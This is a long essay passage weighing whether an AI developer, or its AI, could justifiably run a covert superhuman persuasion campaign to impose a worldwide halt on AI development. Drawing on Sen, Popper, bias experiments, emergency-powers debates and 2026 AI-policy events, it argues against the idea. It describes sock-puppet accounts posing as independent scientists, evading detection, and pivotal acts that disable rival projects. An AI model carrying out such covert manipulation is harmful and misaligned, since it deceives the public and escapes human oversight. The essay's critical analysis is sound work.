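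The death toll is uncertain because many deaths went unrecorded and researchers have to assume how many people would have died anyway. Estimates based mainly on official death records are around 15 million. Sen uses a figure close to 30 million, in line with a 1984 demographic study by Basil Ashton and colleagues. The historian Frank Dikötter, working from provincial archives, puts the toll at 45 million or more. Sen's argument holds for any of these estimates.

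In July 1959 Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter about the failures of the Great Leap. Mao circulated it among the party's leaders, denounced Peng and dismissed him, and officials became even more afraid to report bad news. The worst year of the famine followed. Mao could ignore Peng because the public had no chance to support him, and a persuader who relies on private advisers could ignore them for the same reason.

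Critics of Sen cite several possible counterexamples. By one estimate, the drought in Maharashtra killed about 130,000 people despite the jobs. Some researchers also count the hunger in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67 as a famine, and people starved under elected governments in Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, though the death tolls are uncertain. Whether these cases refute Sen depends partly on how many deaths make a famine "substantial" and how well a democracy has to work to count as one. Tightening either definition can easily save the claim, but it also makes the claim less informative.

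It is also hard to tell how much of India's success in preventing famine was due to democracy. Independent India inherited rules for famine relief that British officials had drawn up in the 1880s. China has had no famine since 1961, which suggests that a government without a free press can learn from a disaster. But China learned after millions of deaths, and Sen mainly claims that free criticism helps governments learn sooner.

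The most important limit, which comes from Sen's own work with Jean Drèze, is that India's newspapers were much better at getting governments to act on a sudden famine than on the less visible hunger that killed people every year. Sen and Drèze calculated in 1989 that ordinary poverty and poor health care caused almost four million more deaths a year in India than there would have been at China's death rates. Over eight years, that is more deaths than China's famine caused.

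A mistaken halt could cause both visible and hidden harm. If inspectors shut down a hospital's diagnostic system, patients would tell a reporter that afternoon. If the halt delayed a cancer treatment by ten years, the patients it could have helped would never know, and critics would have to argue from statistics. Free criticism therefore protects well against clumsy enforcement but less well against lost benefits. It also works only if the people who can act on it are still willing to listen, and a persuader might make them unwilling.

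### Can a worldwide halt be a small step?

The philosopher Karl Popper concluded that governments should make changes they can learn from. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) he contrasts "piecemeal" reform, which changes one institution at a time, with attempts to remake a whole society according to a plan. If a small reform goes wrong, it does limited damage and people can adjust it. When a government changes everything at once, nobody can tell which change caused which result. Because any large plan draws some complaints, the planners also tend to treat complaints as obstruction, and they end up suppressing the reasonable ones with the rest.

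Popper's argument about planners in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) applies directly to a persuader. He argues that planners can centralise power but not the knowledge scattered among millions of people, so they are tempted to use education and propaganda to make everyone's interests and beliefs more alike. In doing so, they lose their last chance of finding out what people really think.

Amodei's waiting period is close to what Popper had in mind. An agency could lengthen it if accidents continued, and Anthropic describes its own 14 days as an experiment. A worldwide ban looks like the opposite. Yudkowsky would reply that Popper's method requires being able to try again after a mistake, which may not be possible with superintelligence, whereas governments can at least lift a ban that turns out to be unnecessary.

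Popper distinguished piecemeal from utopian reform less by size than by how cautious the reformers are and how ready they are for surprises, so a worldwide halt could count as piecemeal if its designers expected to be wrong about some of it. Scher and colleagues make some allowance for error. They sketch a route that begins with hotlines and shared information and reaches binding limits only later. Their proposed treaty has a review conference every three years, and a technical body could adjust the limits as evidence came in, unless the council vetoed the change.

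However, the same treaty has no end date, and every council member must agree to an amendment, so China or the United States alone could keep a bad rule in place. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Scher and colleagues chose these terms because they fear that governments would otherwise loosen the rules under short-term pressure, or that one country's exit would start a race. However, the terms would also make a mistaken halt hard to end.

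How well the reviews worked would depend on what the delegates knew. If open debate had produced the treaty, they would have a record of its critics' predictions and could check which had come true. After a covert campaign, many objections would never have been made, and the campaign might have persuaded the delegates too.

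## When the persuader gains from the outcome

A persuader might also choose the wrong policy because it profits from it. A leading AI developer would probably be best placed to run a superhuman persuasion campaign, since it would have the strongest model before anyone else and could reach millions of people through its own chatbot. It could also gain or lose a lot of money depending on who had to stop. When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, it raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. No company had ever raised as much in a first share sale, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *全球史上最大IPO今晚敲钟！诺奖图灵奖得主联名反对* (2026).

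### How a halt could pay

What a halt would be worth to such a company depends on its terms.

| Policy | How a leading developer gains | How it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Every company stops training stronger models | It keeps the best model without paying to build the next one | It can't deliver the growth that investors paid for |
| Only developers with weak safeguards stop | It has fewer rivals | Hardly at all, if its own safeguards pass |
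| Companies need a certificate before they release a model | Small rivals struggle to get one | It pays for tests and waits for the results |
| Governments restrict models that anyone can download | Customers lose a cheap alternative | Hardly at all, if it keeps its own models private |

Certification and downloadable models were both disputed in 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, which startups would find much harder. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies that keep their models closed stand to benefit from scrutiny of open ones, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

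A greedy developer would have little reason to want a halt that bound every company equally. Investors are betting on far more powerful AI, and much of the $1.5 trillion might vanish if nobody could build it. Axios also observes that the people lobbying hardest for regulation have the most to lose from a slowdown. So self-interest is less likely to inspire a halt than to shape its details, such as which developers count as safe enough to continue, and a covert persuader gets to choose those details.

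### Lying, self-deception and coincidence

Suppose three executives at a leading AI developer each run a secret campaign to halt AI development at every company except their own, arguing that theirs is the careful one. Victor doesn't believe AI is dangerous and wants his rivals to stop because they are catching up. Nina is afraid of what the rivals will build, but the same evidence would worry her less if her own company faced the ban. Ruth is afraid too, and although the halt would make her rich, she would be just as afraid if she had no stake in it.

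Victor knows what he is doing, but Nina can't tell that she differs from Ruth. Both women remember reading the evidence and finding it convincing. They differ in what they would have believed in another job, and neither has had another job to compare. A person's interests can affect which reports she reads twice, which objections she asks a colleague to rebut, and when she decides she has read enough, and each of those choices feels like ordinary diligence.

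Both women are right if the rivals' AI is dangerous. If it isn't, Ruth has a fair chance of noticing, and Nina's chance is much lower.

People who want to do good can end up in Nina's position especially easily. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for a halt to AGI progress, and a co-author who signs himself Gabe describe how in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. They write that many people in AI safety told them privately that AGI progress ought to stop but publicly backed milder policies, because they needed to seem reasonable to gain influence. The essay calls this lying for personal gain. One commenter fairly objected that somebody who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15. But a person who thinks "I need influence in order to do good" will count every gain in influence as a gain for the world, and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show them that they were only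 helping themselves.

### Debaters who drew a side at random

Nobody can give Nina a different job and see what she would have believed. Debating competitions allow a similar test, because the organisers decide at random, shortly before each debate, who will argue for a motion and who against. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, used two international competitions as an experiment. Because the sides were random, the two groups should otherwise have held the same beliefs on average, so any systematic difference must have come from the side they drew.

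The researchers asked the debaters factual questions related to the motion and paid them for accurate answers. Before anyone made a speech, the debaters' answers leaned toward the side they had drawn, and their attitudes had shifted the same way, as Schwardmann and colleagues reported in the first version of the paper. The debaters had also become more confident in their side's case. Paying ten times as much for accuracy didn't remove the effect, and neither did an hour of exchanging arguments with the other side.

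The effects were smaller than in earlier laboratory studies, and debaters who switch sides every few hours are an unusual group. But the debaters had been on their side for only minutes and had little to gain. An executive may have argued one side for years and own shares in the result. That ought to make the problem worse, although no randomized experiment has tested this on people running AI companies.

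The experiment also shows why introspection doesn't help. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 neutral people would accept a claim, and that 60 of 100 people who have to argue for it do. About ten of those sixty believe it because of the side they are on. The researchers can't tell which ten, and the ten can't tell either, because they have reasons for their belief just as the other fifty do.

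In a 1995 study by the economists Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues, pairs of students read the same file about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a bonus for a close guess, and then the pair tried to settle. When the students knew their roles before reading the file, the motorcyclists' guesses were about $18,600 higher than the drivers', and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles only after reading, the gap was about $6,900 and 6% failed. This suggests that most of the bias came from reading the evidence with a side already in mind, as anyone at an AI company does when reading a paper about AI risk.

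In follow-up work, the researchers warned students about the bias. The students' own guesses didn't improve, but they did expect their opponents to be biased. Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better and cut the proportion of failed negotiations from 35% to 4%. A conscientious covert persuader could make such a list too, but she has to want to, and she has to write it without the people who know the weaknesses best.

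Open debate can help the audience even though an hour of argument didn't move the debaters. Someone who hears both teams can allow for the fact that each is too sure of itself. A covert campaign presents only one side and doesn't disclose that it is doing so.

### Would a team get the sum wrong?

In a comment on Critch's 2022 essay against pivotal acts, Scott Alexander agreed that nobody should found a company in order to carry one out. But he thought that a well-meaning team that happened to be able to stop every rival project should perhaps do so. The team would compare the risk that its own AI was misaligned, if it acted now, with the risk that somebody else would build a misaligned AI if it waited. This seemed to him an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, and he asked whether there was any reason to think teams would be systematically biased when they made it.

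The best argument that self-interest would not bias a team toward acting is that the team would die with everyone else if its own AI went wrong, so it has a strong reason to estimate that risk accurately. Acting would also be frightening and probably illegal, and most people would rather let a disaster happen than cause one. AI companies have often had commercial reasons to play down the danger, too. All of these push a team toward waiting, and they may outweigh any pull toward acting.

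The best case for "yes" is that the team has to compare itself with its rivals, after years of hiring people who trust its methods and telling investors that it is more careful than they are. Suppose the true risk is 15% if the team acts and 10% if it waits, so it should wait. If it underestimates the danger from its own AI by a third and overestimates the danger from its rivals by half, it estimates 10% and 15%, and acts. Neither error is very large, and both come from the team's flattering belief that it is more careful than its rivals.

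For persuasion, the answer seems to be yes. Melting the world's GPUs is so terrifying that most teams would recheck their calculations. A covert campaign takes few resources and hurts nobody at first, and the team can stop or deny everything if it goes badly. The persuader therefore keeps the flattering belief, with few of the fears that might have balanced it.

### The leaked bill

Outsiders can't see a person's motive any better than that person can, but they can look for details it would affect. In autumn 2026, Anthropic was circulating a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill in the US Congress. Politico published the text on 16 October.

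*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Labs could pay the independent evaluators who check them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The bill would also override some state AI laws.

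Critics compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's version reads as though business interests won out over safety concerns. Evaluators could certify themselves under the draft, so Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public, but the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from not blocking it.

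Hashim also credits the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that does AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied over the weekend. He explained, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the company had advocated the ideas in public for months, that lawmakers wanted to see them as legislation, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see become law. Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Mowshowitz was unimpressed, because he thinks a company that circulates a bill is telling Congress what it wants.

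Anthropic promised a correction within about two days of publication, though only on one of the points critics had raised. Nobody had to establish why Anthropic wrote the draft as it did. Victor or Nina would have written the same text, and Ruth might have too if she honestly thought officials would abuse a power to block models. Hashim himself thinks the company was protecting itself from a capricious administration that had targeted it. The critics found the one-sided instruction to the court because they knew a developer had written the text and looked for clauses that would suit a developer.

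This wasn't fully covert persuasion, since the lawmakers knew whose draft they were reading. But almost everybody who could have objected saw it only because somebody leaked it. A secret campaign by a small team, or by an AI that does what it is told, might have nobody inclined to leak.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it so that they serve the industry. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan for outside testing and short waiting periods. He had used it before, arguing that Anthropic exploits fear of AI to get the government to act in its favour.

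Some people who want much stricter rules than Sacks does also distrust the source. Leahy told Axios in June 2026 that "regulation should never come from industry" and compared such regulation to letting the players referee the match (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*).

Anthropic's main reply is that its proposals would apply to Anthropic itself. The safety rules it published in June would cover only models trained with more than 10^25 operations, by companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta as the companies covered. When Anthropic backed a California safety bill in 2025, it told the broadcaster KQED that it didn't want to stifle competition or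 even be accused of it.

Most startups would be exempt, which is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wants to bury them in paperwork. The exemption is a weaker answer on open-weight models, because a large rival that gives its models away could face rules that cost a closed company very little. It also does not address whether the biggest companies might prefer cosy rules to competing with each other. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day, which could mean that the three rivals see the same danger or that they share an interest.

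Sacks has interests of his own. He and others on the White House AI team came from Silicon Valley money. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) raises the question of whether that makes the accusation hypocritical, and whether Anthropic is hypocritical to express fear of AI while raising and spending billions to build it. Because readers know what each side stands to gain, they can discount both sides' claims and judge the rules themselves, without deciding which side is purer.

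### The statement before the share sale

On 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, publicly attacked the company's motives. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. It says Anthropic used its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "lobbied for self-serving regulation", and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause development on its own if necessary.

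The signers disagree about AI. Nate Soares thinks superintelligence would kill everybody. Guillaume Verdon, who posts as Beff Jezos, wants AI to develop faster. The psychologist Steven Pinker has long doubted predictions of doom. They could sign the same text because it concerns the company's conduct and motives, and anybody can judge a company's conduct without settling how dangerous AI is.

Some signers would also benefit if Anthropic did badly. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models, and Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, a direct competitor. The statement's website lists these affiliations beside the names, so a reader can discount those two signatures and still notice that Judea Pearl, a computer scientist with no AI company to promote, also signed.

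Anthropic has long answered this kind of criticism by saying that powerful AI is coming anyway, and that it is better to have careful developers at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. Leading the field also gives the company a say in Washington, which Hashim calls a big part of its theory of how it does good. The argument may be right, but Victor, Nina and Ruth would all make it too, and Leahy and Gabe would recognise it. A critic can at least test parts of it in public, for instance by asking what Anthropic did with its say in Washington, and the leaked bill was one answer.

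The statement didn't stop the sale. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its initial range of $70 to $78, and investors asked for nearly seven times as many shares as it was offering. Most of them had probably decided before the statement appeared. Many people won't check a persuader's claims even when scrutiny of its motive gives them a reason to.

### A suspect motive and a true claim

None of this shows that Anthropic is wrong about AI. A tobacco company has an obvious reason to tell people that asbestos causes lung cancer, but the claim is true. Someone's motive affects how much people should infer from their making a claim.

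Suppose a developer that would gain from a halt calls for one 90% of the time if the danger is real and 80% of the time if it isn't. A reader who starts at even odds and learns only that this developer wants a halt should raise their probability that the danger is real to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Suppose also that an independent scientist with nothing to gain calls for a halt 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't. Hearing only the scientist's call should raise the same reader from even odds to 75%.

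If the developer's AI posts the message through accounts that appear to belong to independent scientists, readers end up 75% confident when the evidence justifies only 53%. This happens even if every sentence about AI in the posts is true.

Readers can check an argument's reasoning no matter who makes it, but nobody has time to check everything, so people look hardest where somebody has a reason to mislead them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner op-ed about Amodei, asks for "a modicum of skepticism" because he has so much money in AI. If readers don't know that a developer is behind a proposed halt, they have no particular reason to wonder why it exempts companies with a certain kind of safeguard, and they may never read the exemption.

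Secrecy also keeps an honest persuader like Ruth from showing that she isn't like Victor. In public, she could back a halt that applied to her own company and let people watch her accept the loss. Victor would be reluctant to copy her, because such a halt would defeat his purpose. The halt would even help with Nina, because her judgment of her rivals would no longer decide who got to carry on. In a covert campaign, the public can't see who is giving anything up.

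## The reply that open deliberation is too slow

A persuader could accept every objection so far and still go ahead. It could concede that it might be wrong about the danger, the policy or its own motives, and that secrecy would make the mistake harder to catch. But it could argue that public debate takes years and that there may not be that much time.

### When the corrections come too late

Suppose that an AI able to kill everyone is two years away, and that an open campaign would need five years to win a halt to its development. Over five years, critics could improve the risk estimate, find loopholes in the proposed treaty and ask who was paying for the campaign. But they would have only two years before the AI killed everyone, and nobody would be left to use their corrections.

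Extinction is also irreversible, while a government can lift an unnecessary halt, even if it does so decades late and many people have died of diseases that AI could have cured. So someone who cares about keeping mistakes correctable has a special reason to prevent extinction.

Openness also warns opponents. Companies that would lose money from a halt can start campaigning against it as soon as they see it coming. A lab that announced it had a superhuman persuader might lose control of the system. One commenter on Critch's 2022 essay against pivotal acts predicted that the nearest state would seize any lab that revealed it had AGI.

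To answer this reply, a critic of covert persuasion has to show either that open persuasion can be fast enough or that the persuader is in no position to know that it can't. Listing flaws that public debate has found in past proposals isn't enough, because even excellent debate can come too late.

### The virus research that nobody had banned

The best evidence in 2022 that open deliberation was too slow came from biology. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, doubted Critch's plan to win regulation by demonstrating AI to influential outsiders. He commented that the world had plenty of ideas for regulating gain-of-function research and plenty of frightening demonstrations of it, but hadn't banned it. He asked why a demonstration of AI would work any better.

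Wentworth thought the comparison was, if anything, too kind to Critch, because people know what a plague looks like, whereas the worst problems with AI are hard to notice, and because no huge industry depends on making viruses deadlier. Yudkowsky told Critch to get gain-of-function research banned first, since "that should be vastly simpler", and said they could then talk about the harder thing.

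Another commenter made fun of pivotal acts by imagining someone who releases a harmless virus engineered to make people more willing to ban gain-of-function research. A defender of pivotal acts replied that a fairer comparison would be a harmless virus that made everyone immune to all other viruses. If it worked as advertised, the defender said, then of course someone should release it, because official approval and distribution would take at least a decade while people kept dying. HIV and viral hepatitis alone kill nearly two million people a year.

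But the two imaginary viruses affect error correction very differently. People who catch the protective virus can still report side effects and demand a cure, while those who catch the persuasive one lose some of their ability to object to what it made them support. A covert campaign for a halt is much more like the persuasive virus, so someone can approve of releasing the protective one and still reject the campaign.

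US policy has changed a good deal since that exchange. In May 2024 the White House published rules for reviewing risky pathogen research, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order calling for new rules within 120 days and a suspension of federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, 2025). On 7 May the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most US medical research at universities, stopped accepting new applications for such work.

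The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, 441 days after the order. It bars federal money for experiments that could make a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as spreading more easily or resisting treatment, if the result could seriously harm society. Researchers and institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH director called the policy the first explicit prohibition on this research.

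However, the policy prohibits only federal funding of the research, so a private laboratory that takes no federal money can carry on. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work in the United States would take new legislation. The policy also does not bind other countries. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society for Microbiology, which expects the broad categories to weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Even some scientists who wanted tighter rules fear that the wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

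So Wentworth's statement is still true of the world, though the US government has stopped funding this research. It took about fifteen years to get that far. The alarm began in 2011, when two teams showed they could make a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. The government paused funding for some of this work in 2014 and lifted the pause in 2017. Then a pandemic began, and many people suspect it started in a laboratory. This history should discourage anyone who hopes that open persuasion will stop dangerous AI within five years.

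But some of those fifteen years were spent on a real disagreement. Many virologists believe the research helps them predict pandemics and design vaccines, and they may be right. Anyone who calls the ban "too slow" assumes the virologists were wrong from the start.

Writing the rules was slow too. Trump was convinced by May 2025, but his officials spent more than fourteen months on a job he had given them four months to do. A covert campaign might have convinced a president sooner, but it would not have sped up the rule-writing. A worldwide halt on AI would need a treaty, inspectors and a list of every large data centre, and governments would have to work these out however quickly voters changed their minds.

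The two-day stop on new applications supports the persuader's case better. If the persuader needs only a temporary stop, it could concentrate on the few people who can order one. That would be quick because hardly anyone would be in a position to object, which is also why it would be dangerous.

### The legal case for speed and secrecy

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend quick decisions by a few people in *Terror in the Balance* (2007), their book on the US government's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that in an emergency judges should uphold any government action that has some rational basis, so the government would nearly always win in court.

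Posner and Vermeule defend deference to the president in a crisis by its results. The president's staff have secret intelligence and experience of security, and they can act at once without revealing their plans to the enemy. A court has to hear both sides, usually in public, on a subject its judges don't know well. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?* highlights their further claim that judges and legislators who try to correct a president's mistakes are not very likely to improve matters. Critics of emergency powers worry that frightened officials panic, that majorities push the burdens onto minorities, and that governments never fully give the powers back. Posner and Vermeule think all three worries rest on weak assumptions.

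A persuader inside an AI company could make most of the same arguments. The company's staff understand the models better than any senator does, and they may have test results that they can't safely publish. The company can act in weeks, and a rival that learned of its plans might speed up its own work. The claim about second-guessing helps the persuader most, because if the public does worse than a coin toss on questions about AI, giving it a say makes the decision worse as well as later.

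The argument is much weaker for a secret campaign than for a president. Voters chose the president and can choose someone else. Judges who defer to him know what they are deferring to, and American courts have often become bolder once a crisis has passed. Some scholars who would let officials break the law in an emergency, such as Oren Gross, want them to admit it afterwards and ask for the public's approval. A covert persuader gets people to agree without asking them to defer or letting them know there was a decision to question.

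Its expertise also covers only part of the problem. The staff can know how a model behaves in a test without knowing whether China would keep to a treaty, or how many patients would die waiting for a drug.

### Two nurses and a bag of blood

Stephen Holmes, a legal theorist at New York University, disputes the idea that emergencies call for fewer checks. He begins *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) with a story about his daughter, who was in a coma after a serious fall. Two nurses ran into her hospital room to prepare a transfusion. One read "Type A" aloud from the bag, and the other read the same blood type from the patient's chart. Then they swapped the bag and the chart and read everything aloud again.

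The nurses knew that delay could kill her, but they spent the extra seconds because people in a hurry misread labels, and the wrong blood can kill too. Holmes argues that hospitals write such rules for emergencies because the staff will have no time to think. Under pressure, people freeze, or focus on one danger and miss another, and they hate to admit a mistake. A rule written on a calm day protects them from these failures. It also leaves them room to improvise, since a nurse who has checked the blood type can still invent a treatment for an unusual injury.

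Holmes then gives the best response to his argument, that nurses have seen thousands of transfusions and know what goes wrong, while a terrorist with a nuclear weapon would be something new. He replies that his opponents confuse urgent threats with novel ones. A house fire is urgent but familiar, so firefighters can drill for it. Nuclear terrorism is novel, but the threat will last for decades, so officials have time to consult and revise their plans. They can't write a drill for every case, but they can adopt rules about how to decide, much as a doctor tells patients to get a second opinion before major surgery.

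Superintelligence could be both urgent and novel, and Holmes has the least to offer in that case. A false alarm from the Cold War suggests that a drill can still help. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, displayed a huge Soviet launch. Nobody there had ever seen a real one, but the procedure was to compare the warning with data from satellites and radars. These showed no missiles, and within minutes the officers decided that there was no attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live system. People with no experience of a nuclear missile war could design this procedure because they knew that computers go wrong.

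However, the officers could check the warning against independent evidence, and the nurses could check the bag against the chart. A covert persuader can ask a colleague for a second opinion on its risk estimate, but if the colleague's view comes from the same essays, it's as if both nurses had read the chart and neither had looked at the bag. No satellite can show whether AI will cause a catastrophe in 2029, so the nearest substitute is outsiders with different information and different interests. The persuader could swear a few of them to secrecy, which would be better than nothing, but they might be less independent because it would choose them itself.

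A drill might still be useful for narrower questions that, unlike the chance of extinction by 2036, can be checked quickly. Suppose a lab believes that one of its models has escaped and is copying itself around the internet. Engineers can check that against server logs, and requiring two separate teams to confirm it before anyone raises the alarm would add perhaps an hour.

Holmes admits that some rules are harmful. He cites an intensive-care checklist of five steps, such as washing hands and wearing sterile gowns, which cut bloodstream infections in Michigan by two-thirds within three months. A federal office then stopped its use because the hospitals were studying patients without their informed consent. A persuader could reasonably say that this is how procedure kills people. But public criticism corrected the ruling in about seven weeks. The surgeon Atul Gawande objected to it in the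 *New York Times* at the end of December 2007, and the office had backed down by the middle of February.

Holmes also argues that secrecy and speed may be worth their drawbacks when a government is carrying out a policy, but probably not when it is choosing one. A raid on a terrorist hideout has to be secret, but a decision to invade a country gets worse if nobody can question it. Someone who secretly persuades the world to adopt a halt is making a very large policy choice.

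In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney argued for war with Iraq by saying that the risks of inaction were far greater than the risk of action. Holmes is especially critical of this remark and calls this kind of urgency "spurious", because every action leaves something else undone. Arabic-speaking intelligence officers sent to Iraq, for example, could no longer look for terrorists elsewhere. Similarly, a campaign that convinces everybody to demand a total ban uses up attention that might have gone to inspections or better security at the labs. The persuader has to compare its plan with those alternatives as well as with doing nothing.

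### Doing the thinking beforehand

Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, agrees with Holmes about preparation but worries more about citizens than about officials. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she argues that leaders use emergencies to get people to stop thinking, and that people give in because they assume they can't both think and act quickly.

Scarry's simplest counterexample is cardiopulmonary resuscitation. When a stranger collapses, a bystander can act both quickly and thoughtfully, pressing on his chest within seconds, because doctors worked out beforehand what helps and the bystander has practised it. Scarry's larger examples include farming communities in Saskatchewan that agreed in advance how they would help each other, and Switzerland, which built enough shelters for its whole population.

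In earlier writing about 11 September, Scarry made a more dramatic comparison, between the passengers of United Flight 93 and the US military. Hijackers took over the plane at 9:28 that morning. The passengers phoned their families, learned that other planes had hit the World Trade Center, discussed what to do and voted. At 9:57 they attacked the hijackers, and the plane crashed in a field instead of reaching Washington. The military, meanwhile, had failed to stop another plane from hitting its own headquarters, the Pentagon, at 9:37. Scarry argues that ordinary people who consulted each other did better than a centralised system built for speed.

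This isn't quite fair to the military, which had only a few minutes' warning about the Pentagon plane. The passengers also had advantages that people debating AI lack. There were only a few dozen of them, they had the same evidence, and they would all die if they got it wrong. The argument about AI is slow mostly because people disagree about whether AI puts them in that kind of danger.

Scarry's idea still suggests how open persuasion could become faster. People can have the argument before an emergency, and agree on what would count as one and who would do what. The employees' letter of July 2026, which asked for tools to slow AI down, was a step in this direction. The new US policy on pathogens is a small example of planning for emergencies by shortening review instead of dropping it. An independent board normally has 90 days to review a risky project, but in a declared public health emergency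 it can use a faster procedure that takes no more than 30.

The persuader answers that governments should have started preparing years ago and didn't, and Scarry has little to offer a country in that position. But this answer is weaker than it looks, because a covert campaign needs preparation too. Its team has to create accounts with believable histories, test messages and learn how to avoid detection. A team with a year to do that could use the year to write down the conditions for an emergency halt and argue for them openly.

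### Assuming that the bomb is ticking

Holmes and Scarry both discuss what to do in an emergency, but the persuader first has to show that there is one. The objection from error is that the persuader may have misjudged the danger. The persuader replies that if catastrophe comes before the debate ends, there will be no time to correct anything. That's true, but it only matters if catastrophe is coming that soon, and the only reason offered for thinking so is the persuader's own judgment.

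It is also a stronger claim than saying that the danger is real. By the median estimates of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, even with rapid progress, nine-tenths of this century's danger comes after 2030. Hubinger's estimate gives the world much less time. A persuader who acts secretly because there's no time for debate has to be right about the date as well as the danger, and forecasters have an especially poor record with dates. (They have mostly expected AI progress to take longer than it did, which is a point in the persuader's favour.)

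Philosophers have dealt with a similar argument about torture. In the usual story, the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. It will go off in a few hours, he won't say where it is, and torture would make him talk. Most people feel that they would have to allow the torture. David Luban objects in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005) that people react this way because the police in the story are certain. They know that there's a bomb, that they have the right man, that he will tell the truth, and that nothing else will work in time, whereas real interrogators have a suspect who may know something.

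Henry Shue admitted in 1978 that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like the story. His *Torture in Dreamland* (2006) explains why that admission justifies so little. The story conveniently assumes, for example, that the prisoner breaks quickly and tells the truth, and it ignores the need to train and employ torturers before there is a bomb. Once a government has torturers, it uses them for other purposes. Holmes makes a related point, that defenders of unchecked power are drawn to the ticking bomb story because it makes long-term concerns look ridiculous.

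One real case came unusually close to the story. In September 2002 a law student named Magnus Gäfgen kidnapped an eleven-year-old boy in Frankfurt, and the police arrested him after he collected the ransom. The deputy police chief, Wolfgang Daschner, believed the boy might be dying and ordered an officer to threaten Gäfgen with severe pain. The police had the right man, and the threat soon made him tell them truthfully where to look. But he had killed the boy on the day of the kidnapping, so the threat could not have saved him.

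Daschner acted reasonably on what he knew, and many Germans sympathised with him. He had also recorded his order in the police file, which let a court examine his decision. The court convicted him in 2004 but gave him only a suspended fine.

A covert campaign for a halt rests on at least as many assumptions as the torture story:

1. AI will cause a catastrophe unless something stops it.
2. The catastrophe will come before an open campaign could succeed.
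3. The halt that the persuader has chosen would prevent it.
4. The covert campaign would bring about the halt in time.
5. Nobody will expose the campaign and discredit the cause.

If each of the five assumptions is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about one in three. Each sounds fairly safe alone, and someone who tells the story in one sentence ("we had a year, nobody would listen, so we made them listen") can easily forget how many there are. The equipment would also outlast the emergency, as Shue says of torturers. A company that had built a system for secretly changing voters' minds would still own it after the halt.

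The defence of the protective virus, like the torture story, assumes that the method works as advertised, which removes the need for a way to notice mistakes. Real emergency medicine can go wrong. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu that resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed tens of millions of people, and President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people that autumn, but the pandemic never came. Doctors noticed extra cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, among people who had received the vaccine, and officials stopped the programme in December.

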